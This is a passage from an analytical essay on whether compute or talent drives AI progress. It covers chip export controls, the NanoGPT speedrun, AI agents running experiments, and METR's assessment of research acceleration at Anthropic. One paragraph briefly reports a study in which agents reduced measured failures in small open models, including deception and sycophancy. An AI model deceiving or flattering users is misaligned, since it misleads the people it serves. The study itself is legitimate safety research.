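The restrictions were also far from complete. Chinese labs could rent advanced chips in overseas data centres, and smugglers brought others into China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to stop much of this renting. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

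Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, reportedly expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all remote access to Nvidia chips. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources for this forecast. Moonshot has an interest in making US chip restrictions sound harmful. But if the forecast is sincere, people who have worked with limited compute for years don't believe that ingenuity could quickly make up for losing more of it.

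### Other differences between Chinese and American labs

In *["How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question](#)*,

 tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capabilities into two parts. One is homegrown and comes from domestic compute, talent and data. The other comes from the United States, through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models in research. A small gap in performance could mean that Chinese researchers are unusually good at saving compute, or that they got a lot of help from the second part.

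Talent differs too, and the differences don't all favor DeepSeek. American frontier labs pay junior researchers more than Chinese labs do, and Epoch AI reports that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. If American labs have both better-paid researchers and more chips, their lead can't be due to chips alone. But if a shortage of chips has made Chinese researchers better at saving compute, export controls have changed talent as well.

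American and Chinese labs may have different aims. Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts say American companies push performance as far as possible, while Chinese companies accept somewhat weaker models for greater efficiency. A weaker Chinese model is therefore not necessarily a failed attempt at a stronger one.

The controls also affected every Chinese lab at once, so no similar group kept full access to chips. American companies are a poor substitute because they differ in all these other ways. The November rule may allow a better comparison, since some Chinese labs relied more than others on rented overseas chips. Researchers could measure how quickly each lab's models improved before and after the rule, and see whether the heaviest renters slowed down most. If American companies restrict distillation at the same time, the comparison will work only if the heaviest renters weren't also the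 heaviest distillers.

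## How much skill matters when compute is equal

Entrants in a contest or controlled test can all use the same machines, unlike Chinese and American labs. If their results still vary widely, hardware can't be the reason, though luck may matter as much as skill.

### Experts with eight hours and the same GPUs

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a test of this kind in 2024. *RE-Bench*, by Wijk and colleagues, reports 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 machine learning experts at seven research engineering tasks. Everyone who tried a given task had the same hardware. One task was to make a training program run faster without changing its results, and another was to use small training runs to predict the best settings for a larger one. The starting code scored 0, and a strong reference solution scored 1.

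The results varied widely. Eighteen per cent of attempts scored zero, 58 per cent made some progress, and 24 per cent matched or beat the reference solution. But at least 51 of the experts made only one attempt, so a high score could reflect skill, a lucky first idea or a task that suited the person.

Extra compute helps more if experts' results differ because of luck rather than skill. Suppose every expert has a 24 per cent chance of matching the reference on each attempt. An expert who tries four times, using four times the GPU-hours, has a 67 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But if the same quarter of experts always succeed and the rest always fail, more attempts don't help anyone. According to *WeirdML Time Horizons*, the participants could use language models, which may have narrowed the differences between them.

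The best AI agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts on the same tasks with two hours per task, but with 32 hours in total the experts scored twice as high as the agents. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as earlier Gemini models on the two tasks described above. Its overall score on five of the seven tasks was still well below the company's warning level for automated research.

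### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public contest, *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), has tested skill on fixed hardware for much longer. Entrants compete to train a small language model on eight H100s until its loss on a set of web pages falls to 3.28, and the fastest time wins. They can change almost anything except the stream of training text, and they must submit enough runs to show that their result wasn't luck.

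| Date | Record | Main change or record-setter |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Starting code |
| October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon, a new optimiser |
| November 2024 | 5.0 minutes | A faster library for attention |
| January 2025 | 3.0 minutes | Many small changes by six people |
| Autumn 2025 | 2.3 minutes | Many small changes |
| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | The 77th record |
| June 2026 | 1.29 minutes | An AI system from the company Recursive |

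Wang (2026) reported the June record. By March, contestants had already made training 31 times faster. Anyone using the original code would have needed about 250 H100s to match that speed, even if the work divided perfectly. Knowledge therefore replaced a lot of compute, but the winning code is public, so it gives nobody a lasting advantage.

METR (2026) counted 36 contributors to the 77 records. Keller Jordan, the organiser, or You Jiacheng contributed to 14 of the first 20 improvements on Jordan's list. But newcomers could still do well. The main record-setter of autumn 2025, who wrote *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, didn't work in AI, had studied language models for six months in their spare time and paid for the experiments personally. At two dollars per GPU-hour, a 2.3-minute run on eight H100s costs about 60 cents.

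People's time cost much more than GPU time. In July, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement took very roughly $2,500 of human labour. The same money would rent enough GPU time for several thousand runs.

### Which ideas set the records

One METR researcher, helped by an AI coding assistant, sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times and newly invented ones 1.6 times. The researcher judged that fairly straightforward ideas made training 21 times faster, which leaves a speedup of about 1.5 times for the deeper ones. Success in this contest mostly required knowing what others had published, spotting what might help and getting it to work. Invention became more common once entrants had used up the known methods, accounting for one of the first 20 records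 and a third of the later ones.

That early invention was Muon, an optimiser, which is the rule for adjusting a network's parameters after each batch of text. Ordinary optimisers may change a table of parameters strongly in a few directions and barely at all in others, whereas Muon makes the change about equally strong in every direction. If a proposed change has a strength of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, Muon brings both close to 1. It does this with a short series of matrix multiplications, which GPUs do quickly, and stops at a rough answer because Jordan found that strengths between about 0.7 and 1.1 worked well. By Jordan's estimate, a network trained with Muon learns as much from two-thirds of the text, and Muon adds less than 2 per cent to the running time.

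### A contest with a thousand entrants

The speedrun's list includes only successes. A contest with many entrants could show how much their results vary, but there is little published information about that from the largest recent one. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes this eight-week contest, held in 2026 with more than 1,000 participants and 2,000 submissions. Entrants had to train a model in ten minutes on eight H100s and fit it, with its code, into 16 megabytes. The score was the number of bits the model needed to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower was better.

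OpenAI's simple baseline scored 1.22. According to Runpod, the cloud company that provided GPUs, the best score fell to 1.1228 within five days and 1.0565 by the end. About 60 per cent of the improvement therefore came in the first five days. On a separate track for unusual approaches, half the leaderboard entries beat the baseline.

These scores are a poor measure of individual skill because entrants could see and build on each other's work. Many submissions made small changes to the leading ones, often with the help of AI coding agents. Entrants also had unequal compute for experiments. The contest's guide set no limit on the hardware they could use before their final run. OpenAI offered $1 million in free compute, enough for about 375 full-length runs each if 1,000 people had shared it evenly. Someone with a private cluster could have tried many more ideas. The speedrun has the same weakness,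 since its rules also cover only the final run.

OpenAI still thought the contest revealed enough about people to use it for recruiting. It also gave outsiders a way into the field. A self-taught entrant with no computer science degree, who wrote *OpenAI Parameter Golf*, valued it as one of the few places that judged people by what they could do.

### Repeated runs on identical machines

Testers can run the same AI agent several times, which makes it easier to separate skill from luck. In *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Prime Intellect gave 18 AI models identical machines with eight H200 GPUs and no internet access. The agents worked on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes and allows changes only to the optimiser and related settings. They started from a recipe that took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600.

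The best agent, running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, got down to 2,726 steps, which closed 82 per cent of the gap. The weakest agent to set any record closed 7 per cent. But Fable 5 had almost nine days, and many others had less than three. After 24 hours, the best results of the models still running ranged from 3,010 to 3,240 steps. Two runs of the same model typically ended 54 steps apart, so luck alone is unlikely to explain that 230-step range.

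Every agent had the same experiment compute at that point, but not the same total compute, because some models take more compute to run. Differences among AI models also can't show how much human researchers differ. But every experiment left a record, so the results help explain how one researcher gets more out of the same GPUs than another. Prime Intellect found that almost all the models generated the same winning ideas, but the best ones were better at choosing, running and interpreting experiments.

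### How choosing experiments saves compute

Suppose two researchers, Ana and Ben, each need 100 GPU-hours to test an idea. One in five of Ana's ideas works, but only one in 20 of Ben's. On average, Ana needs 500 GPU-hours to find an idea that works and Ben needs 2,000. With four GPUs each, that takes Ana about five days and Ben about three weeks. If Ana can also design an equally reliable test that uses a tenth of the compute, she needs only 50 GPU-hours, and Ben would need 40 times as much compute to keep up.

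Part of this skill is knowing how much evidence is enough. Two runs of the same recipe end with slightly different losses if they start from different seeds, which set the random numbers used in training. Halving this noise cuts the number of runs needed to detect a small gain by three-quarters. Some of Prime Intellect's agents worked out that comparing two recipes on the same seed could reduce the noise. The stronger agents repeated borderline tests on three seeds and used eight only when the result looked promising enough.

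Weaker agents often rejected an idea after one run, or because their own code had crashed. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful method because of bugs in its own code. The best agents retested failed ideas after other parts of the recipe had changed. One late retest by Fable 5 saved 31 steps.

Careful thought can replace some experiments, but not all. Kimi K3 used a simulation that needed little compute to improve the matrix multiplications in the Muon optimizer, until each update had almost exactly equal strength in every direction. When it tried the change in real training, the loss was slightly worse.

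The human record-setter of 2025 advised testing any plausible idea quickly and learning from the result, rather than spending much effort predicting which ideas will work. That is good advice when a run costs 60 cents, because 20 failures cost about $12. If each test took 10²² FLOP, 20 failures would cost about $380,000. Contests with cheap runs may therefore understate the value of good judgement.

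### Cheap inventions that spread

Outside contests, research that needs little compute can contribute to leading models. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 inventions used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, then estimated the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. By these estimates, about half of the inventions would have been possible with no more than eight H100s.

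The table shows six of them. The costs are based on the same H100 price and utilisation as before, so they are what the experiments would cost today, not what the inventors paid.

| Invention | Where most of its authors worked | Cost today | Hardware, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, for splitting text into tokens (2016) | University of Edinburgh | $17 | 0.02 |
| Transformer (2017) | Google | $75 | 0.09 |
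| AdamW, an optimiser (2018) | University of Freiburg | $33 | Unknown |
| RMSNorm, for keeping training stable (2019) | University of Edinburgh | $260 | 0.15 |
| ZeRO, for spreading a model across many GPUs (2020) | Microsoft | Negligible | 51 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Stanford University | $1,200 | 2.6 |

FlashAttention speeds up attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with the others. For a text of 8,000 tokens, each attention head calculates 64 million scores, and ordinary software writes them all to the GPU's main memory and reads them back. As *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) explains, FlashAttention loads small blocks of data into the chip's much faster internal memory and processes each block there. It never stores the full table of scores, so memory use grows in proportion to the text's length rather than the square of its length.

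The method gives mathematically the same result as before, so researchers don't need a large training run to find out whether it makes a big model worse. That makes this kind of work well suited to a small group. ZeRO also needed very little total compute, but testing it required many GPUs at once.

A list of successes can't show how likely small projects are to succeed. Suppose 18 of the 36 inventions came from 9,000 small projects and the other 18 came from 90 large ones. Then one small project in 500 succeeded, compared with one large project in five. Barnett also counts only the experiments in the published papers. This leaves out failed attempts and later tests at large scale, which a richer lab may have paid for.

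Complete logs of research attempts make it possible to calculate a success rate. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI agents made about 10,000 runs and used 14,000 GPU-hours. They beat the then-current human record, but when the rules required new ideas, none of theirs improved on the baseline. RE-Bench includes failed human attempts, but its eight-hour limit is too short for people to invent something like FlashAttention. A useful success rate for human researchers would require a record of every project a large group started, including the ones it abandoned.

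Inventions that need little compute may also be getting rarer. Barnett found that the compute used for new inventions grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding those that took almost none. If hardware use also keeps rising, the typical invention in 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s. But people tend to use the chips they have, so this trend doesn't prove that new ideas need that many.

### From small contests to large models

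Methods that win a small contest may do little for a large model, but most of the speedrun's gain seems to have carried over. In October 2024, Jordan used the speedrun's code to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 12 times the usual size. The model matched the original GPT-2 on a test of common sense for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's earlier version. This cut the cost by a factor of 2.5, while the small model trained about 3.5 times faster than with the original code, although the two comparisons use different measures.

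Some individual ideas from the speedrun have been used well beyond it. METR notes that the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 were trained with Muon. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher whose code set the speedrun's starting time, also used many of its ideas in nanochat, which can train a model better than GPT-2 for about $73, according to a note quoted by Willison (2026). But Jordan expects that some of the contest's tricks won't work at larger scale. The contest can also miss ideas whose benefits grow with compute, which are the "dark energy" in the title of *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*.

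Contests also attract people who expect to do well, and many who do badly never submit anything. The results therefore don't measure how much skill varies among researchers in general. If the entrants are all strong, the contest will make skill look less important than it is.

Equal hardware during a contest doesn't make up for unequal practice beforehand either. Jordan worked out many of Muon's details in an earlier contest with small images. That practice was cheap, and the 2025 record-setter needed only six months of spare time to become competitive. But few people outside big companies get to practise large training runs on thousands of GPUs, so some of what looks like talent there may come from earlier access to compute. Organisers could test this on a smaller scale by lending GPUs to randomly chosen newcomers for six months before a contest, then comparing their results with those of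 newcomers who got none.

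## Research done by AI systems, where compute buys labour

Machine learning labs once used GPUs almost entirely for experiments and training runs. They can now also use them to run a model that writes code, proposes experiments or searches for a proof. Because the model does work that researchers would otherwise do, a lab with too few researchers can partly make up for the shortage by buying more chips.

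Compute and talent only partly merge when AI systems do research. A GPU running an agent can't run the agent's experiments at the same time, and the quality of the agent's work is limited by its model. Some of the best models are available only to the companies that built them and people those companies choose, so access to unreleased models has become a third resource alongside compute and talent.

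### How far compute can replace people

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a simple model of the merger. Research consists of many tasks. On a task that AI can do:

work done = human labour + efficiency × inference compute

On every other task, only human labour counts. Efficiency is how much research work a unit of compute yields. The tasks complement each other, so a shortage of work on one holds back the rest. Tadepalli sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.61. (This is separate from the elasticity between researchers and experiment compute.)

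The table applies Tadepalli's formula to a lab that divides its people and compute among the tasks as well as possible. It shows the lab's research output as a multiple of what the same people would produce without AI.

| AI labour, relative to human labour | AI can do half of the tasks | AI can do nine-tenths of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 |
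| Unlimited | 5.9 | 370 |

If AI can do only half of the tasks, a lab gains little by increasing its AI labour from 10 to 100 times its human labour, because people still have to do the other half. Access to a stronger model can therefore help a lab more than a larger cluster. A lab with the better model and 10 times as much AI labour as human labour outperforms one with the weaker model and unlimited compute.

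Tadepalli built the model this way because simpler ones treat researchers as interchangeable. In those models, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible, and the same doubt applies to many copies of a weak AI system. The model leaves out experiment compute, so the table shows what AI labour could achieve in a lab that never had to wait for an experiment.

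Making every employee work four times as fast is worth much more than hiring four times as many similar people, because some steps can't start until others finish. Greenblatt makes this argument in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Redwood Research). A lab that uses its chips to run more agents in parallel mostly gets the equivalent of more employees, which is the less valuable kind of labour.

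Money alone doesn't buy access to the strongest models. Greenblatt was writing about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had described in April 2026 but not released to the public. He complained that outsiders had almost no evidence about how much it sped up research. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), thinks AI companies also run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as outsiders do. That is a loose remark rather than a measurement, but it fits the earlier estimates of the hardware gap.

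### Three discoveries

Three results from 2026 show what this combination of people, models and compute can do. The best known is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

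The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) both that proof and a 76,000-line version posted on 25 November. No referee could have read the first version, which would take more than six months at one line a second without a break, but automatic checking made it possible to trust it. The second version would take 21 hours to read at the same speed.

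Alpöge contributed a professional mathematician's sense of which approach to follow, at least in the early stages. Other number theorists have this sense too, but few of them work at the company that makes Claude. Someone with the same access but no mathematical training might not have known how to direct the model. The case can't show how much either advantage mattered, because nobody else tried the same problem under the same conditions.

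The second result came from a startup, Physical Superintelligence, which proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in early November, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). The theorem implies that, for yes-or-no questions about a body of data, a quantum computer can't answer on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The company's research system found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have gone through and understood it.

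Here people supplied the conjecture and built the system that worked on it. The system ran a non-public model from Anthropic. A small company could settle a famous problem without a frontier lab's training budget, but only because a frontier lab gave it access to its model. A university group with equally good ideas but no access would have had to use a weaker model, and might have failed or taken much longer.

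The third case is the easiest to price. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge. Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found the attack in 60 hours, for about $100,000 in usage costs. It effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving a 128-bit key's strength, for example, would make it about 18 billion billion times easier to break. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

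HAWK is the strongest of the three cases for compute replacing scarce expertise, because many able people had looked for weaknesses during two years of expert review and missed this one. At two dollars an hour, $100,000 would rent about 830 H100s for those 60 hours, though a usage price also covers the company's other costs. A well-funded university group could raise that much, but in April 2026 it couldn't simply have bought access to the model.

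All three succeeded, but if only one search in 20 like the HAWK search does, each discovery costs $2 million on average. They also come from mathematics and cryptography, where an argument can often be checked without running a large experiment. In machine learning, an agent that proposes a better way to train models still needs GPUs to test it.

### Good at solving, weaker at choosing

Anthropic has tested AI agents on machine learning research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents look for ways to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

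This is better evidence than a single discovery, because people and agents worked on the same problems. But comparing the best ideas favours whoever makes more attempts. If each of the 28 researchers offered one idea, the agents tried 280, and the two sets were equally good on average and equally varied, the best idea would come from the agents 91 per cent of the time. That advantage matters to a lab, which cares about the best method and may not mind how many failures came before it. It comes partly from compute, though, and doesn't prove that an agent thinks of better ideas than an experienced researcher.

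The failures were also measurable and the models were small, so the agents could find out which ideas worked without using much compute. Choosing among untested projects is a different skill. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with experts' labels. The best model picked the proposal experts preferred 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for human judges.

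Tossing a coin for each of 92 pairs would give a score of 60 per cent or more about once in 25 attempts, so even the best model's lead over guessing is uncertain. The gap between models and people is clearer, and it hadn't closed by November, when Sarah Wang reran the test for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two newer models scored near chance and one scored slightly below it. The below-chance score is probably bad luck, but the rerun provides no evidence that newer models, which are much better at mathematics, are also better at this test.

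Expert labels are an imperfect standard, since experts may prefer familiar ideas and nobody knows how most of the rejected proposals would have turned out. If the labels are roughly right, the model's weaker judgement wastes compute. A lab might have 100 pairs of projects, each with one that would succeed and one that would fail, and enough compute to run only one from each pair. The model's choices would give 60 successes and the human judges' choices 77, or 28 per cent more from the same chips. Running both projects in every pair would find all 100 successes but use twice the compute, which makes sense only when each test needs little.

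Prime Intellect's agents differed in the same way on the speedrun. Nearly all had the winning ideas, but only some tested them well. Agents seem able to replace people first in work where feedback is cheap and clear. Researchers who choose expensive experiments well may become more valuable for now, because agents can propose far more ideas than any lab can test.

### Inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how much AI speeds up research at a frontier lab. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

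METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's version of Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the 1.4 figure. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

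Unreleased models affect the result too. Mowshowitz notes that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added the newest internal models. Someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Outsiders therefore lack both the best research tools and some of the evidence on how well those tools work.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

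Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the full version.

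METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also disclosed that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. These disclosures make the assessment more trustworthy than a company's own announcement, but readers still cannot verify its central judgement.

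In the same assessment, METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers saw "signs of life". One employee felt "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code", according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary written by an AI system. If that is typical, AI has relieved the company's shortage of programming labour, but the company is still short of compute and of the ideas that talent supplies.

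### How much extra labour that implies

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than double the labour, because labour is only one of the inputs. Greenblatt assumes that about two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one-third from larger training runs. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast for overall progress to double:

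⅔ × 2.5 + ⅓ = 2

If software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45 and experiment compute stays fixed, speeding up algorithmic progress 2.5-fold takes 5.3 times the labour. Cotra starts from similar assumptions but adds that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months researchers would need a larger boost to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that boost at about tenfold, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic employees informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

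People are poor judges of this, however. In an earlier METR trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. Kwa (2026), also of METR, therefore started from something Anthropic had counted. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped with nothing else:

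gain in labour = 8^0.5 = 2.8

The result hardly changes whether code and other work are complements or substitutes, because the change in time spent coding and the implied gain per hour nearly cancel. If code and other work are strong complements, researchers would have moved much of their time from coding to other work, so an eightfold rise in code would mean AI had made each hour of coding vastly more productive. If they are close substitutes, researchers would have spent nearly all their time coding, and a smaller gain per hour would explain the same rise.

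The quality of the code is a bigger problem. In METR's trial, programmers with AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per finished task. If the true factor at Anthropic is about 1.8, the estimated gain falls to around twofold. People may also write code that adds little to research and that they wouldn't have bothered with before. Kwa settled on a gain of about 2.5 times from coding agents alone, but notes that others at METR disagree with the analysis.

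Models improved between Kwa's estimate in July and Cotra's in November, but the difference between 2.5 and 10 is still very large. Some of it may come from the assumption in Cotra's calculation that experiment compute grew no faster than before.

### Tadepalli's objection

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli questions that assumption and therefore METR's figure of 80 per cent. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so each extra GPU for experiments becomes more useful. A sensible lab would then give them more GPUs.

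The formula shows how many. The gain from another unit of compute depends on how much labour the lab has for each unit. If AI quadruples the lab's labour, that ratio quadruples, and another unit of compute is suddenly worth far more than it costs. If its price doesn't change, the lab should keep adding compute until it has four times as much, when the ratio is back to where it started. Software progress then speeds up by:

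4^0.55 × 4^0.45 = 2.14 × 1.87 = 4

On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55 per cent of this gain and compute for 45 per cent, whatever the size of the original boost. Tadepalli treats METR's 80 per cent as the combined effect of both, so AI labour accounts for 44 per cent of the acceleration (0.80 × 0.55) and experiment compute for 36 per cent (0.80 × 0.45). METR attributes the remaining 20 per cent to other causes.

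METR's statement about training compute doesn't answer this objection, because final training runs use only a small part of a lab's research compute. But METR also reported seeing no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next year. Tadepalli explains, in Barlark's summary, that Anthropic can buy more of it.

The shares depend heavily on the exponents. Greenblatt considers labour exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, as well as 0.55, and the table shows the result for each.

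| Exponent on labour | AI labour's share | Experiment compute's share | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 56% | 24% | 20% |
| 0.55 | 44% | 36% | 20% |
| 0.30 | 24% | 56% | 20% |

Tadepalli argues that labour's exponent should be no higher than 0.55, citing Epoch AI's estimates that AI companies spend more on research compute than on staff. If companies spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, the exponent should be below one half. But some of that research compute now runs AI agents. Counting that part as spending on labour would raise the exponent, and nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

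The argument also assumes that the price of extra compute stays constant, which Tadepalli accepts is probably false. A lab that wants more GPUs for experiments has to buy them in a tight market or take them from training and paying customers. If each further GPU costs more than the last, the lab will add fewer, and AI labour will account for more of the combined gain. But for labour to account for 80 per cent of it, the cost of an extra unit of compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of experiment compute. That seems steep for a company whose total compute spending was growing so fast.

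Perhaps Anthropic couldn't shift compute to experiments quickly enough. For labour to supply 80 per cent of the combined gain, the company would have had to make less than a third of the best adjustment, measured on a logarithmic scale. If AI had quadrupled its labour, for example, experiment compute would have risen only about 1.5-fold. Tadepalli would be "shocked" by such a slow response, since allocating compute is one of a frontier lab's main decisions. That is a reasonable guess about how a company behaves, but it isn't evidence of what Anthropic did.

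METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. In the example above, the AI labour alone would have made progress 2.14 times as fast and the extra compute alone 1.87 times as fast. Those are gains of 1.14 and 0.87, but the two together give a gain of 3, so about a third of the improvement required both. If the lab bought the extra chips because AI had given it more to test, METR could fairly credit AI with the whole improvement. Someone deciding whether to limit labs' research compute needs Tadepalli's answer, because a limit would remove the part of the improvement that depends on the chips. Tadepalli argues that attributing a large share of progress to compute strengthens the case for such limits.

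Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concluded that extra labour had made research about twice as fast without compute running short. Davidson thought this ruled out the strongest claims that experiments hold everything back, though a compute shortage could still emerge. Two weeks later, Tadepalli argued in a post that experiment compute had grown along with labour. If so, Anthropic never tested whether compute becomes a bottleneck when labour grows alone.

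The estimate of how productive the researchers have become also depends on whether experiment compute kept pace with labour. If it did, a 2.5-fold speed-up in algorithms would need only 2.5 times the labour, instead of 5.3 times. This matches Kwa's estimate from July, though the match may be a coincidence. A doubling of progress is therefore compatible with a fairly modest gain per researcher at a company that can also pay for the extra experiments. Under the same formula, a university group with the same agents and a fixed set of GPUs would speed up by a factor of only about 1.7.

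Monthly figures for research compute could settle much of this if they separated experiments from running AI agents. Compute growth at the old rate wouldn't be enough to support Tadepalli, because it already contributed to the earlier pace of progress. Anthropic has proposed publishing how much of its research is done by AI and how it allocates compute, and the two measures would be most useful together. METR had planned to check how the company divides its compute between safety work and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment.

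### More ideas than anyone can test

Scientists elsewhere also seem to be producing ideas faster than they can test them. Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, in *AI in Science: Early Insights*. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they thought it saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI makes some stages of research easier, later stages such as testing and checking become the bottleneck.

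Google sells AI tools, and the hours saved are the scientists' own estimates, which METR's trial with programmers gives good reason to doubt. The answers about backlogs may be more credible because they are less flattering to AI. A growing backlog doesn't prove that research has slowed, since a scientist with twice as many hypotheses can pick better ones to test. But it makes picking well more important, and the evidence from TASTE suggests that AI helps least with that.

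The survey covers science in general, so many of these hypotheses probably remain untested for lack of laboratory time, patients or materials. In machine learning, researchers mostly wait for GPUs. A student with four GPUs can now get a hundred plausible ideas from a model in an afternoon, but will still need months to test a handful of them at a useful scale.
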